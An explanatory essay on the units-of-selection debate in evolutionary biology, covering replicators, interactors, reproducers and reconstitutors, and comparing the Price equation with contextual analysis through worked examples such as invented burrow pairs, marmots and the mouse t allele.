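# Replicators, interactors, beneficiaries and owners of adaptations: four questions about units of selection

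## What is the dispute over units of selection about?

In evolutionary biology, a unit of selection is an entity that biologists describe as selected, such as a gene, an organism, a group of animals or a species. Biologists and philosophers have argued since the 1960s over which of these count as units of selection. They disagree partly about facts, such as whether groups of animals ever succeed or fail as groups, and partly about what the term means. Different writers have attached different conditions to it, so an entity that meets one writer's condition may not meet another's.

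### Natural selection in a herd of deer

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Units and Levels of Selection* (2005), the philosopher of biology Elisabeth Lloyd starts with a herd of deer in which some run faster than others. The faster deer escape predators more often, so on average they leave more offspring, which tend to be fast as well. Over many generations, the average deer gets faster.

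Suppose a herd has 50 fast deer and 50 slow ones. A fast deer leaves three surviving offspring on average, a slow deer leaves two, and every fawn inherits its parent's speed (ignoring for now that a fawn has two parents). The next generation has 150 fast deer and 100 slow ones, so the fast share rises from 50 percent to 60. A generation later it is 69 percent. Now suppose instead that speed is a matter of luck at birth, and half the fawns are born fast whatever their parents were like. Fast deer still leave more offspring, but the fast share stays at 50 percent.

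A gene is a stretch of DNA that parents pass to their offspring and that affects how the offspring develop. Alleles are alternative versions of a gene. A deer has two copies of most genes, one from each parent, and its genotype is the set of alleles it carries. Its phenotype is the set of traits that those alleles and its surroundings together produce, including its build, physiology, behavior and running speed. Fitness is expected success in surviving and reproducing. In the invented herd, it was three for a fast deer and two for a slow one. A lineage is a line of ancestors and descendants, which can last indefinitely and change over time.

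In the deer case, almost everyone would agree that selection acts on the individual deer, because speed is a trait of the whole animal. A herd has a speed only as an average of its members' speeds, and a liver cell doesn't have one at all.

### Three conditions and many candidates

The arithmetic of the herd, though, does not depend on deer. Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, reduced Darwin's argument to three conditions:

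1. Variation: the individuals in a population differ in form, physiology or behavior.
2. Differential fitness: the different types survive and reproduce at different rates.
3. Heritability of fitness: parents that contribute more to future generations tend to have offspring that also contribute more.

The population evolves as long as all three conditions hold. Offspring can resemble their parents through genes, other material in the cell or culture. Competition for scarce resources is not required either. Two strains of bacteria in a broth with food to spare still undergo selection if one divides faster than the other. The "individuals" also do not have to be organisms.

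Molecules can meet these conditions. Lewontin described experiments in which Sol Spiegelman and colleagues put RNA, a chemical relative of DNA, into a tube with its building blocks and an enzyme that copies it. Copying errors produced variants that multiplied at different speeds. When the tube also held a substance that interferes with copying, a resistant variant doubled every 2.0 minutes and the original every 4.1. Without that substance, both doubled every minute. Cells can meet the conditions too. A tumor, for example, is a line of cells that reproduces faster than its neighbors and crowds them out.

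When applied to a group of animals, "phenotype" means the group's make-up, such as the proportion of fast deer in it. "Death" means the extinction of the whole group, and "reproduction" means the budding off of new colonies with the same make-up. A species can likewise outlast other species when its surroundings change. For example, rats and house mice happened to suit human settlements and multiplied enormously, while wild relatives that could not leave the old habitats died out or nearly did.

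Levels that meet the conditions can still differ in importance, and Lewontin mainly compared their "efficacy as causes of evolutionary change". He used a theorem of the geneticist R. A. Fisher, according to which the mean fitness of a population rises at a rate equal to the genetic variance in fitness. In a version for separate generations, the rise equals the variance divided by the mean, and the invented herd fits this version. Its mean fitness starts at 2.5 and the variance is 0.25, so the predicted rise is 0.1, and the mean does rise to 2.6 in the next generation. Lewontin noted that the theorem fails in several common situations, for example when the fitness of a type depends on how common the type is. He kept its qualitative conclusion that variation in fitness among the units limits how fast selection can change them.

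Groups do badly on this test because they pass on their traits less faithfully than organisms do. They also usually outlive many generations of their members, so few groups die or form new groups in the time that many organisms die and reproduce. Lewontin concluded that selection among populations must almost always be weaker than selection among individuals.

He knew of two well-documented exceptions. One is an allele called *t* in the house mouse. A male with one *t* and one normal allele should pass each to half his offspring, but about 85 percent of his effective sperm carry *t*. Selection among chromosomes therefore raises the frequency of *t*. Males with two copies are sterile, so selection among organisms lowers it. House mice also live in very small breeding groups in which one or two males dominate, and sometimes all the males in a group have two copies. The group then dies out,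 so selection among groups also lowers the frequency of *t*. Its frequency in the species depends on all three processes.

The other exception is the myxoma virus, which Australia introduced to control rabbits. At first it killed more than 99 percent of the rabbits that caught it. In later years fewer died, partly because the rabbits had become resistant. But when researchers gave virus from the wild to laboratory rabbits, they found that it had also become milder. Lewontin argued that selection among individual virus particles could not explain this change. His explanation was that each rabbit carries a separate population of virus. Mosquitoes spread the virus and do not bite dead rabbits, so a population that quickly kills its rabbit goes extinct before it can spread.

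### How "the" unit became a quarrel

If three levels of selection can act on one mouse allele, it seems odd to ask for the one true unit. But the dispute began earlier, over a more specific claim. Lloyd (2000), in *Groups on Groups*, traces its modern form to 1962, when Vero Wynne-Edwards claimed that evolution produces adaptations for the good of the group. His central example was population size. He argued that animals limit their own numbers so that the group does not exhaust its food.

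A herd of deer living off limited vegetation illustrates the difficulty. A deer that eats faster and breeds more than its restrained neighbors leaves more offspring, even if the whole herd eventually starves. Restraint should therefore disappear within the herd unless selection among herds is strong enough to preserve it. George Williams argued in 1966 that biologists did not need to invoke such strong group selection. Many supposed group adaptations result from ordinary selection among organisms, and others from kin selection, in which an allele spreads because it makes its bearer help relatives who are likely to carry the same allele. Under a rule William Hamilton published in 1964, such an allele spreads if the benefit to the relative, divided by the cost to the helper, exceeds one over their degree of relatedness. For full siblings, whose relatedness is one half, the benefit must be more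 than twice the cost.

Williams held that an adaptation had to be a complex trait that solves a particular problem the environment poses, and that a group-level adaptation had to come from selection among groups. He and the biologist John Maynard Smith took a claim of group selection to mean that groups had such adaptations. Population geneticists in the tradition of Sewall Wright, who studied how the division of a population into small groups affects its evolution, used a less demanding standard. They asked whether the different fates of groups change the population. In the 1970s one of them, Michael Wade, showed in laboratory experiments that selection among groups produces such change. Maynard Smith replied that this was not "real" group selection.

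Both sides could be right about their own question. Wade's results did not show that groups acquire complex adaptations, but the selection in his laboratory could have been effective without them. Maynard Smith came close to saying this in 1987, in a passage that Lloyd reprints. He wrote that he "may be partly responsible" for a semantic confusion over "group selection". He explained that he had taken the phrase to require groups isolated enough to evolve as units, while others had meant only that selection acted on groups.

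### Dawkins's replicators and vehicles

Richard Dawkins tried to reframe the argument in *The Selfish Gene* (1976) and again in 1982. A deer's genotype does not survive it intact, because sexual reproduction shuffles the alleles and each fawn receives only half of them. An allele, however, can last for thousands of generations as copies. Dawkins called anything that can be copied in this way a replicator. He preferred the word to "gene" because genes might not be the only replicators and he did not want to rule out others by definition, according to another entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

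Lloyd, in a handbook chapter also titled *Units and Levels of Selection*, describes two distinctions Dawkins drew among replicators. The DNA in a chicken's egg is a germ-line replicator because it may have an unlimited line of descendants, while the DNA in the chicken's wing is a dead-end replicator. A replicator is active if it influences its own chance of being copied and passive if it has no effect on the phenotype. Dawkins cared most about active germ-line replicators because he expected the living world to be full of adaptations that preserve them.

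The deer is a vehicle, which Dawkins defined as any fairly discrete entity that houses replicators and that one can regard as "a machine programmed to preserve and propagate the replicators that ride inside it". He did not deny that selection acts most immediately on vehicles. He complained that biologists since Darwin had been arguing about whether the vehicles were organisms or groups, when a debate over units of selection ought to be about replicators. He accordingly gave *The extended phenotype* (Dawkins, 1982) the subtitle "the gene as the unit of selection".

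In the interview *This Is My Vision Of "Life"* (2015), Dawkins said that replicators and vehicles are both units of selection, "but in different senses". His distinction makes it hard to defend calling either one "the" unit of selection. If he is right, a biologist who says the unit is the gene and another who says it is the organism need not disagree.

The choice of replicators also does not settle which vehicles count. Okasha (2009) points out in *Units and levels of selection* that selection at many levels can be seen from the gene's point of view. For example, the *t* allele's advantage among sperm, the sterility of some males and the extinction of small groups all change how common *t* is. Someone who tracked only that frequency would record the outcome accurately but would not know that groups of mice were dying out.

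### Four questions under one name

The philosopher David Hull thought that even Dawkins's replicator was doing two jobs, being copied and affecting its own survival through its effects on the world. Hull (1980), in *Individuality and Selection*, gave the second job to a separate entity, the interactor, which replaced the vehicle. Lloyd found two questions too few for the disputes over groups and species, and in 1988 added two more, which she developed further in 1992 and 2001. The full list is short:

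1. The replicator question, from Hull in 1980: which entity passes on its structure in copying?
2. The interactor question, also from Hull in 1980: which entity meets the environment as a whole, in such a way that some replicators spread more than others?
3. The question of who owns the adaptation, from Lloyd in 1988: which entity has the adaptation that selection built?
4. The beneficiary question, also from Lloyd in 1988: which entity gains in the long run from the process of selection?

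In the deer example, the replicator is usually the allele and the interactor is usually the individual deer. The deer also owns any adaptations for running that selection has produced. Dawkins would say the beneficiary is the allele, because of his view of what it means to benefit. With only the allele and the deer to consider, it is easy to confuse the questions without noticing. Problems arise with groups and species, which may be interactors without owning adaptations, as in the argument between Wade and Maynard Smith.

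Lloyd is the best-known chronicler of this dispute, but she also takes a position in it with her list. The list persuaded one of the main participants, Maynard Smith, who wrote in 2001 that she was right to blame much of the confusion on authors who used the same terms with different meanings, though he feared that the confusion "will not easily be ended".

A more radical diagnosis is that the dispute has little substance. Realists about units of selection think there is a fact about the level at which selection acts, while conventionalists think that choosing a level is only choosing a description. The philosophers Philip Kitcher, Kim Sterelny and Ken Waters lean toward conventionalism. They hold that the units problem disappears once biologists recognize that they can describe every selection process in terms of genes, and Sterelny and Kitcher add that selection has no targets. Lloyd (2005),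 in *Why the Gene Will Not Return*, rejects these claims. Neither term specifies which of the four questions it applies to, and a person could consistently be a realist about what interacts with the environment and a conventionalist about who benefits.

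## What is copied, and what meets the environment?

Hull distinguished replicators, which are copied, from interactors, which affect survival. These two roles have different requirements. If a deer has an allele for longer legs, its cells copy the allele whenever they divide, which requires only enzymes and raw material. For the allele to affect survival, there must be a whole deer, with lungs and muscles to match the legs, and a predator for it to outrun, such as a wolf.

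Hull (1988), in *A Mechanism and Its Metaphysics*, defined four terms that depend on one another:

- A replicator "passes on its structure largely intact in successive replications".
- An interactor "interacts as a cohesive whole with its environment", and this interaction makes replication differential, meaning that some replicators get copied more than others.
- Selection is a process in which interactors multiply or die out at different rates and so cause the replicators that produced them to persist at different rates.
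- A lineage persists indefinitely as a result of replication, whether or not it changes along the way.

Godfrey-Smith (2000) notes in *The Replicator in Retrospect* that the 1980 versions of the definitions required a replicator to pass on its structure "directly" and an interactor to interact "directly" with its environment.

If none of a gene's copies could be copied in turn, the gene would not be a replicator, because a replicator's structure has to continue through a sequence of copies. The definition of selection also excludes changes due to luck. Suppose a rockslide kills ten deer, and eight of them happen to be slow. The alleles for speed become more common, but the slow deer did not die because they were slow. Biologists call such a change drift, and for Hull it is differential replication without interaction.

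Lineages are what evolve. One deer can grow and age, but only a line of deer can gradually turn into a different kind of animal. Hull concluded that no lineage can also be a replicator or an interactor. Replicators and interactors are too tightly organized to change without limit, and a lineage is too loosely organized to interact with its environment as a whole.

### Moths, molecules and wasps

One entity can be both a replicator and an interactor. The RNA molecules in Spiegelman's test tube were both, since each one's structure affected how fast the enzyme copied it. Hull thought the earliest entities to undergo selection must have been like this. DNA still interacts with its surroundings in a small way, because the double helix has to unwind before the cell can copy it. But the properties that help with copying are usually different from those that help with interaction, and a structure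 with two functions tends to perform neither very well. Hull thought this was why the two roles eventually went to different entities.

In the peppered moth, the replicator and the interactor are clearly separate. When soot darkened the tree trunks of industrial England, birds found pale moths more easily than dark ones. A bird sees and eats a whole moth, so the moth is the interactor. But sexual reproduction breaks up each moth's combination of alleles, so the replicator is the allele for dark wings.

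The level at which replicators and interactors are found can change. Hull's example was a colonial wasp whose hives start the season with several queens. At first the individual wasps are the interactors, but once only one queen survives, the whole hive is the interactor. Replicators can also change size. In a large and varied population, where chromosomes often exchange segments, only short pieces of DNA survive intact for many generations. If the population shrinks to a few animals, an entire genome may be passed on as one replicator.

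### Why "interactor" replaced "vehicle"

Dawkins would call the moth a vehicle. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Replication and Reproduction* (2001), the trouble with that word is that it suggests replicators ride inside the vehicle and program it. That may describe how genes relate to the organism that develops from them, but little else. The mouse's *t* allele succeeds among the sperm because of its own effects there, so it would have to be its own vehicle, and a piece of DNA cannot ride inside itself. The word also suggests something passive, whereas Hull needed a word for a cause.

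Dawkins and Hull also disagreed about the relative importance of the two roles. Dawkins came to think that a clear account of selection should leave organisms out, and in 1994 he wrote that he had coined "vehicle" "not to praise it but to bury it". Hull's definition of selection needs both roles because it describes how the fates of interactors change the proportions of replicators.

Hull also wanted terms that would apply outside ordinary genetics. When a germ enters the body, immune cells called B cells mutate at a very high rate. The cells that bind to the germ multiply, and the binding gets stronger as the response continues. Hull counted this as selection, even though it happens within one lifetime and offspring do not inherit the result.

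### Brandon's two labels

The philosopher Robert Brandon thought others had underrated Hull's distinction, and in 1982 he argued for separate names for the two debates. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Units and Levels of Selection*, he proposed "units of selection" for the debate about replicators and "levels of selection" for the debate about interactors. In the moth case, the unit would be the allele and the level would be the organism.

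"Level" suits interactors because they can exist at many ranks, sometimes several at once, as in the house mouse. How to tell which ranks have one is a separate problem. But Brandon's labels clash with much of the older literature. Lewontin's *The Units of Selection*, for example, is largely about levels in Brandon's terms. Even after Brandon's relabelling, Lloyd's encyclopedia entry discusses both questions, along with the two she added, under the single heading of units and levels.

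### Does selection need copying?

Few participants in the units debate kept arguing about replicators. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes this largely to a tacit agreement to call the replicator, whatever it turned out to be, "the gene". Geneticists had disputed how long a piece of DNA could be and still count as one replicator. That length depends on how often chromosomes exchange segments, and Dawkins accepted that without such exchanges each whole chromosome would be a replicator.

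In the 1990s critics challenged the replicator concept itself. Lewontin objected that genes do not replicate themselves, because proteins make new genes and use the old ones only as models. Godfrey-Smith agreed that this was a fair complaint about some of the language and suggested that "replicatee" would often be a better word. His own definition does not specify what does the copying. Y is a replicate of X if Y is similar to X in the relevant respects and X was involved in causing Y in a way that accounts for the similarity. A photocopy is therefore a replicate of the original page, even though the machine does all the copying.

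Genes are replicators because a change in the original tends to show up in the copy. Thumbs don't meet this test. A child's thumbs resemble its mother's, but her thumbs did not cause the resemblance, and if she had lost one in an accident, the child would still have two.

Godfrey-Smith's definition also bears on a disagreement between Hull and Dawkins about organisms that reproduce without sex. Dawkins held that only the genome of such an organism is a replicator, partly because the organism cannot pass on changes in its own structure. Hull's counterexample was the paramecium, a single-celled pond creature that passes changes in its outer layer directly to its offspring when it divides. Godfrey-Smith agreed with Hull that asexual organisms can be replicators, but rejected his further claim that sexual organisms can be too if their species has little genetic variation. However similar the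 parents are, neither alone accounts for the offspring's overall resemblance to it.

He argued more broadly that evolution by natural selection can happen without replicators. Lewontin's condition of heritability requires only that offspring resemble their parents more than they resemble random members of the population, so offspring do not have to be copies.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a numerical example. A population consists of one individual of size 0.75 and one of size 1, so the average is 0.875, and both reproduce without mating. The smaller one has three offspring, of sizes 0.5, 0.75 and 1. The larger one has four, two of size 0.75 and two of size 1.25. None of these four is the same size as its parent, but the average size in the new generation is about 0.893. This increase comes from selection, because the average would have stayed at 0.875 if both parents had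 left equally many offspring with the same family averages.

When inheritance is much weaker, the population average still rises, but by less. If the average sizes of the two families differ by only a fifth as much as the parents' sizes did, the population average rises to about 0.879.

A defender of replicators can answer that these cases mix selection with other processes. Offspring that differ from their parents add variation that selection did not produce, much as mutation does. The replicator account would then describe what selection does by itself, while Lewontin's conditions describe what happens when other processes act as well. This answer requires a standard for what counts as a copy, and that standard varies with how precisely traits are measured. Two deer can have the same speed to the nearest mile per hour and different speeds to the nearest hundredth. Without a reason to prefer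 one scale of description, it is somewhat arbitrary to say that replication has occurred.

Birdsong is harder to fit into the copying role. A young bird hears an adult sing, and the song leaves a trace in its brain. When the young bird later sings the song, other young birds can learn it. The song therefore alternates between sound and neural structure, and an error at either stage can reach the next bird. Hull's 1980 definition seems to exclude birdsong, because the structure does not pass directly from song to song, but his 1988 definition can include it. Godfrey-Smith considered birdsongs good candidates for replicators. But the more stages and outside influences a process has, the harder it is to identify any one thing that accounts for the resemblance. In the extreme case, we can say only that the whole network of causes somehow transmits variation.

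Wilkins, Stanyon and Musgrave argue in *Selection without replicators* that there were no replicators at the earliest stage of the origin of life. On their account, stable cycles of chemical reactions that captured more material and energy prevailed over others, and this selection produced molecules that replicate. Godfrey-Smith, by contrast, suspected that replicators were especially important early on. If Wilkins and his coauthors are right, Hull's definition of selection, which mentions replicators, cannot cover the process that produced the first ones.

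Replicators may still be important today. Godfrey-Smith cites an argument by Maynard Smith and the biologist Eörs Szathmáry that, given how chemistry works, perhaps only nucleic acids such as DNA can reliably transmit an open-ended range of biological variations. But Gould and Lloyd (1999), in *Individuality and adaptation across levels of selection*, treat interactors rather than replicators as the causal units of selection.

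### Reproducers

Griesemer (2000), in *Development, Culture, and the Units of Inheritance*, wanted to replace the replicator with a different concept. He was responding to developmental systems theory, whose supporters deny that genes have a privileged role in development. Some of them held that the replicator is the entire life cycle, including everything an organism needs to develop. Griesemer asked what it would mean for a life cycle to replicate. If it means only that the parent's properties reappear in the offspring, then "replication" is just another word for a correlation between parents and offspring.

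His alternative, the reproducer, is an entity that makes offspring out of its own material, and those offspring can develop, which includes acquiring the ability to reproduce. A fawn begins as a fertilized egg that was part of the doe, and it grows into an animal that can breed. The doe is therefore a reproducer, even though the fawn is not a copy of her and may resemble her only slightly. She is not a replicator, because she does not pass on her structure intact.

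Replicators remain as a special case. Griesemer classifies inheritance as a kind of reproduction, and replication as inheritance that uses an evolved coding mechanism. DNA fits this scheme because each new double helix keeps one strand of the old one, but a photocopy does not because it contains no part of the original page. Griesemer also used the concept to preserve a distinction between biological and cultural evolution, which some developmental systems theorists had given up. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Hull was open to the idea.

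Retroviruses, such as HIV, are the main difficulty for Griesemer's definition. A retrovirus carries its genes as RNA. Inside a host cell, an enzyme makes a DNA version of them, and the cell then uses the DNA to make new RNA and a new coat for it. Godfrey-Smith objected that no part of the parent virus becomes part of its descendant, so the definition leaves out something that plainly evolves by natural selection. Griesemer replied that the RNA and DNA strands pair up along the way, which he counts as material overlap. He also thought that Godfrey-Smith had read too much into the overlap requirement, since the main idea was that parents cause their offspring. But causing cannot be enough, because the photocopy would then count as offspring too.

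In 2009, Godfrey-Smith proposed a looser notion of reproducer that drops the material requirement, as part of an argument for a single kind of unit. Under this notion, we need only know "who came from whom, and roughly where one begins and another ends". He called the retrovirus a scaffolded reproducer, one that relies on another entity's machinery to reproduce.

### Reconstitutors

Even this looser notion requires a parent. Some squid produce light with the help of bacteria, which each young squid takes in from the sea. The squid descends from other squid and the bacteria from other bacteria, but the combination has no parent combination. Even so, the combination and the light it produces recur in every generation.

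Veigl, Suárez and Stencel (2022), in *Rethinking Hereditary Relations*, introduce the term "reconstitutor" to cover such cases. A reconstitutor is the structure that results when various elements or processes actively recreate a particular variant of a trait in each generation, whatever the elements are made of and whether or not they come from a continuous line of ancestors. Genes can fit this definition, but the new term is needed for entities that are rebuilt in each generation without copying and without material from a predecessor.

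In one of their examples, some of the traits that let vampire bats live on blood depend on bacteria, most of which come from the bats' surroundings. The bacteria belong to many separate lineages, and together they recreate the traits in each new generation. Different combinations of bacteria produce different variants of the traits, which persist in the bat population. A reconstitutor differs from a replicator in not needing an earlier structure that accounts for the later one, and from a reproducer in not needing a parent.

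The argument for going this far resembles the one about the origin of life. Reliable ways of passing things from parent to offspring themselves evolved, so a definition of heredity that requires them would exclude whatever came before them. Veigl and her coauthors also think biologists have mistaken the best-known form of heredity, transmission from parent to offspring, for heredity in general.

Hazelwood (2025) traces the disagreement about animals and their microbes to two accounts of natural selection. One requires stable lineages, so a combination like the squid and its bacteria is not an evolutionary individual. The other requires stable traits, and under it the combination can be one. Hazelwood accepts a modest pluralism, with a different kind of individual for each account.

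### Is the role still worth anything?

Critics of these wider concepts worry that the copying role now requires little more than reproduction, and the role of reconstitutor does not require even that. Godfrey-Smith had raised a similar worry about developmental systems theory. If every part that reliably reappears in a life cycle is a replicator, then stomachs, thumbs and leaves are replicators, and the concept "seems to collapse".

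The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the reconstitutor "overly liberal" for two reasons. First, it would be hard to predict how a population will evolve without knowing what passes from one generation to the next. Second, the concept blurs the distinction between selection, which changes the proportions of existing variants, and mutation, which changes the variants themselves. Population genetics treats the two as separate processes.

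For Veigl and colleagues, a reconstitutor must come in variants, and something must actively maintain those variants. Sunlight reaches every generation of squid, but it is not a reconstitutor because the squid do not inherit competing versions of it. Veigl and colleagues also distinguish heredity from the tools biologists use to trace it. Lineages are easier to follow than recurring combinations of bacteria, but that does not show that heredity occurs only in lineages.

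Godfrey-Smith responded to the collapse by separating two things that people had expected replicators to explain. One is how each generation rebuilds a complicated body, where the whole life cycle matters. The other is why the offspring of fast deer are faster than the offspring of slow deer. A narrow concept of a replicator is useful here for identifying something that can differ between parents and make their offspring differ in the same way.

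The reconstitutor works less well for the second task. Suppose bats with one mix of bacteria have more young than bats with another, and all the young get their bacteria from a supply that the parents do not affect. Both mixes will recur, but the difference in breeding success will not make the more successful mix any more common among the young. That mix could still become more common in the population if the bats that carry it live longer. Differences in breeding success can change the next generation only if young bats tend to end up with their own parents' mix, and a biologist would then have to find out how they get it.

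## How can one tell which level is the interactor?

An interactor has to make a difference to what gets copied. If a herd of deer is an interactor, the number of fawns a deer leaves should depend partly on which herd it lives in, and not only on how fast it runs. Biologists have two main statistical methods for measuring this, and they often give different results.

An invented population of six animals, living in pairs in three burrows, illustrates the disagreement. Each animal is either watchful (trait value 1) or not (trait value 0), and the pairs are (1,1), (1,0) and (0,0). The animals reproduce asexually, and offspring have the same value as their parent. The average value starts at 0.5.

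Watchfulness could affect fitness in different ways. In the silent case, a watchful animal that sees a predator slips away without calling. Its fitness is 1 plus its own watchfulness value, and its partner gains nothing. In the alarm case, it calls out, and both animals benefit equally from the pair's watching. Each animal's fitness is then 1 plus the pair's mean value.

| Pair | Fitness of each animal, silent case | Fitness of each animal, alarm case |
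|---|---|---|
| (1,1) | 2 and 2 | 2 and 2 |
| (1,0) | 2 and 1 | 1.5 and 1.5 |
| (0,0) | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 |

In both cases, the six animals leave nine offspring. In the silent case, six of the nine are watchful, so the average rises to 0.667. In the alarm case, 5.5 of the nine are watchful on average, so the average is 0.611. Intuitively, the pair is an interactor only in the alarm case, where an animal's success depends on its partner.

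### The Price equation

In 1972 the population geneticist George Price showed how to divide the total change into a part between groups and a part within them:

mean fitness × change in the mean trait = Cov(W, Z) + E(W × ΔZ)

Here W is a group's mean fitness, Z is its mean trait value, and ΔZ is the change in that value within the group over one generation. E is the average over all groups. Cov is the covariance, which measures how far two quantities rise and fall together. It equals the average of their products minus the product of their averages. *The Price Equation Program* gives the usual reading, in which the first term is the change due to selection between groups and the second is the change due to selection within them.

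In both cases, the three pairs have mean values of 1, 0.5 and 0 and mean fitnesses of 2, 1.5 and 1. The average of the products is 11/12 and the product of the averages is 3/4, so the covariance is 1/6.

The cases differ in the second term. In the silent case, the mixed pair leaves two watchful offspring and one unwatchful one, so its mean rises from 1/2 to 2/3. Multiplying that rise of 1/6 by the pair's fitness of 1.5 and averaging over the three pairs gives a second term of 1/12. In the alarm case, no pair's mean changes, so the second term is zero. Adding the two terms and dividing by the mean fitness of 1.5 gives the increases already found, from 0.5 to 0.667 in the silent case and to 0.611 in the alarm case.

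No animal in the silent case gains or loses anything through its partner. The (1,1) pair does well because it contains two animals that would have done well anywhere. Yet on the usual reading, selection between pairs accounts for two thirds of the change. *The Group-Level Consequences of Sexual Conflict in Multigroup Populations* avoids the Price equation because the equation can make such a by-product of individual selection look like selection among groups.

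Lloyd's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds an objection that it credits to Griesemer. When biologists apply the equation to a single level, the second term measures how offspring differ from their parents, which is a matter of inheritance. When they apply it to two levels, the same term measures selection within groups. Lloyd takes this as a further reason to stop using the equation for selection at several levels. That seems too strong, because the equation always gets the total right and the mistake is to treat its first term as the effect of a cause.

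### Contextual analysis

The rival method is a regression, introduced to the study of selection by Heisler and Damuth (1987), in *A method for analyzing selection in hierarchically structured populations*. They wanted to know whether group membership has to come into the explanation of why some individuals are fitter than others, and if so, which properties of the group matter. In its simplest form the regression fits this equation to the data:

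individual fitness = constant + b × own trait + a × group's mean trait

The group coefficient, a, is the difference in fitness that goes with a one-point difference in the group's mean trait when the individual's own trait stays the same. The individual coefficient, b, is the difference in fitness that goes with a one-point difference in the individual's own trait when the group's mean stays the same.

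We can find a by comparing the watchful animals in the (1,1) pair with the watchful animal in the (1,0) pair. In the silent case all three have a fitness of 2, so a watchful animal's partner makes no difference to its fitness and a is 0. In the alarm case the animals in the (1,1) pair have a fitness of 2 and the watchful animal in the (1,0) pair has 1.5. Fitness differs by 0.5 when the pair's mean differs by 0.5, so a is 1. We can find b by comparing the two animals in the (1,0) pair. In the silent case their fitnesses differ by 1, so b is 1, and in the alarm case they are equal, so b is 0.

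Contextual analysis gives the same total change as the Price equation. Mean fitness times the change in the trait equals a times the variance of the group means (1/6) plus b times the variance of the individual values (1/4). The result is 1/4 in the silent case and 1/6 in the alarm case. But in contextual analysis, the whole change in the silent case counts as individual selection.

Contextual analysis also has problems. In *Multilevel Selection and the Partitioning of Covariance*, Okasha (2004) compared three techniques and found none wholly satisfactory. The one based on the Price equation indicates group selection even when fitness depends only on the individual's own trait. The other two, including contextual analysis, can indicate it when all groups are equally fit.

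The burrows also illustrate the second problem. Suppose each burrow has food for exactly two offspring, and the trait is greed instead of watchfulness. An animal's fitness is 1 plus its own value minus the pair's mean, so in the mixed pair the greedy animal has 1.5 offspring and its partner has 0.5. Every animal in the other pairs has one. Every pair therefore leaves two offspring, but the regression gives an individual coefficient of 1 and a group coefficient of −1, which looks like group selection against greed.

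A defender of the method can rightly say that a greedy partner harms an animal and that the regression should record this. But Hull's definition requires the interactor itself to make replication differential, and here no pair does better than any other. A nonzero group coefficient shows that an animal's companions affect its success, but this isn't enough to make the group an interactor.

The regression also assumes that the effects of an animal's own trait and its group's trait add together. If watchfulness worked only when both animals in a burrow had it, each animal in the (1,1) pair would have a fitness of 2 and every other animal a fitness of 1. The fitted coefficients would be the same as in the alarm case, 0 for the individual and 1 for the group, so an analyst who looked only at them would miss that the equation gets all six fitnesses wrong.

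The coefficients also depend on whether an animal counts as part of its own group. *Price's equation made clear* describes a regression from kin selection theory that uses the partner's trait instead of the group's mean. In the alarm case, it would give the animal's own trait and the partner's trait a coefficient of one half each, because each contributes half of the mean. Contextual analysis gives the animal's own trait a coefficient of zero because it includes the animal in the group. Even so, the level of selection need not be a matter of convention. Bourrat (2021), in *Facts, Conventions, and the Levels of Selection*, defends a realist view that identifies genuine levels by looking for functional units.

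### Marmots in Colorado

In *Multilevel selection on individual and group social behaviour in the wild*, Philson, Martin and Blumstein (2025) applied contextual analysis to 19 years of records on yellow-bellied marmots, which are ground squirrels that live in colonies. They used more than 40,000 friendly interactions, such as grooming and play, to map each group's social network. They then regressed each marmot's survival and reproduction on its own position in the network and on the structure of the whole network.

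Adult females reproduced more successfully if they had fewer direct partners but were only a few social links away from the rest of the group. Adult females and yearling males were more likely to survive hibernation in groups that would not easily split in two, perhaps because marmots that hibernate together keep each other warm. Neither level had a detectable effect on survival in summer, when predators cause nearly all deaths.

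The average strength of selection was 1.03 (standard error 0.43) for group traits and 0.76 (standard error 0.26) for individual traits. These figures are evidence against the old assumption that selection on groups must be much weaker than selection on individuals, but they are not good evidence that it was stronger. Some of the group results were no longer statistically significant after Philson and colleagues corrected for the number of tests.

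The way the marmot study scaled its traits raises a further problem. It measured each marmot's sociability relative to its own group in that year, and each group's relative to all the other groups. If we do the same in the silent case, fitness becomes 1, plus the animal's departure from its pair's mean, plus the pair's mean. The group coefficient is now 1 instead of 0, although nothing about the animals has changed. This scaling reintroduces the by-product that contextual analysis was supposed to remove. The effect is harder to gauge in the marmot study, because its group measures are not simple averages of the individual ones, but part of the apparent selection on groups could come from the marmots' own sociability.

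Philson and colleagues say that only experiments can show what causes what. A good burrow, for instance, might both hold a group together and keep its members alive.

### The *t* allele in mice

The house mouse's *t* allele does well among sperm and badly in males with two copies, and Lewontin argued that it also disappears when whole groups die out. The case for involving groups began with a model that overestimated how common *t* is. Bennett recounts in *Population Genetics of T/t Complex Mutations* that this 1957 model, by the geneticist D. Bruck, assumed an infinite population with random mating and predicted that *t* would make up between 30 and almost 50 percent of the alleles at its place on the chromosome. In wild mice the figure was about 10 percent.

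Some variants of *t* kill every embryo with two copies. Carrier females pass such a variant to half their offspring, and carrier males pass it to a larger share, m. The proportion of carriers among adults then settles at 1 − √((1 − m)/m), so if m is 0.85, 58 percent of adult mice should be carriers. Bennett estimated that about 25 percent of wild mice were carriers.

In 1960 Lewontin and the geneticist L. C. Dunn simulated small populations on a computer, drawing the sperm and eggs for each generation at random. A population of ten males and ten females behaved much like an infinite one. But in a population of about eight mice, which is about the size of real breeding groups, *t* was almost certain to disappear eventually, though a single carrier male could bring it back.

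Researchers tested this on Great Gull Island, off New York, where the mice had no *t*. In 1956 and 1957 they released carrier males in one small area, and over the next decade the allele spread across almost the whole island. But none of the 39 mice sampled between 1969 and 1972 had it. The experiment ended in 1974, when some pet-store mice escaped into the population.

The island result supports the simulation, but it doesn't show that groups are interactors. A group that loses *t* by chance survives, and the loss is drift. Lewontin's argument for group selection, first made in 1962, requires the group itself to die because all its males are sterile. That can happen only with variants whose two-copy males survive to adulthood. When two copies kill the embryo, groups with many carriers lose more embryos, but each embryo dies because of its own genotype, as in the silent case.

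In Bennett's tally of *t* variants from wild mice, one lethal type was almost twice as common as all the others combined. So for most wild *t* alleles, the low frequency is evidence that living in small groups matters. Only the sterile variants give a clear example of selection at three levels.

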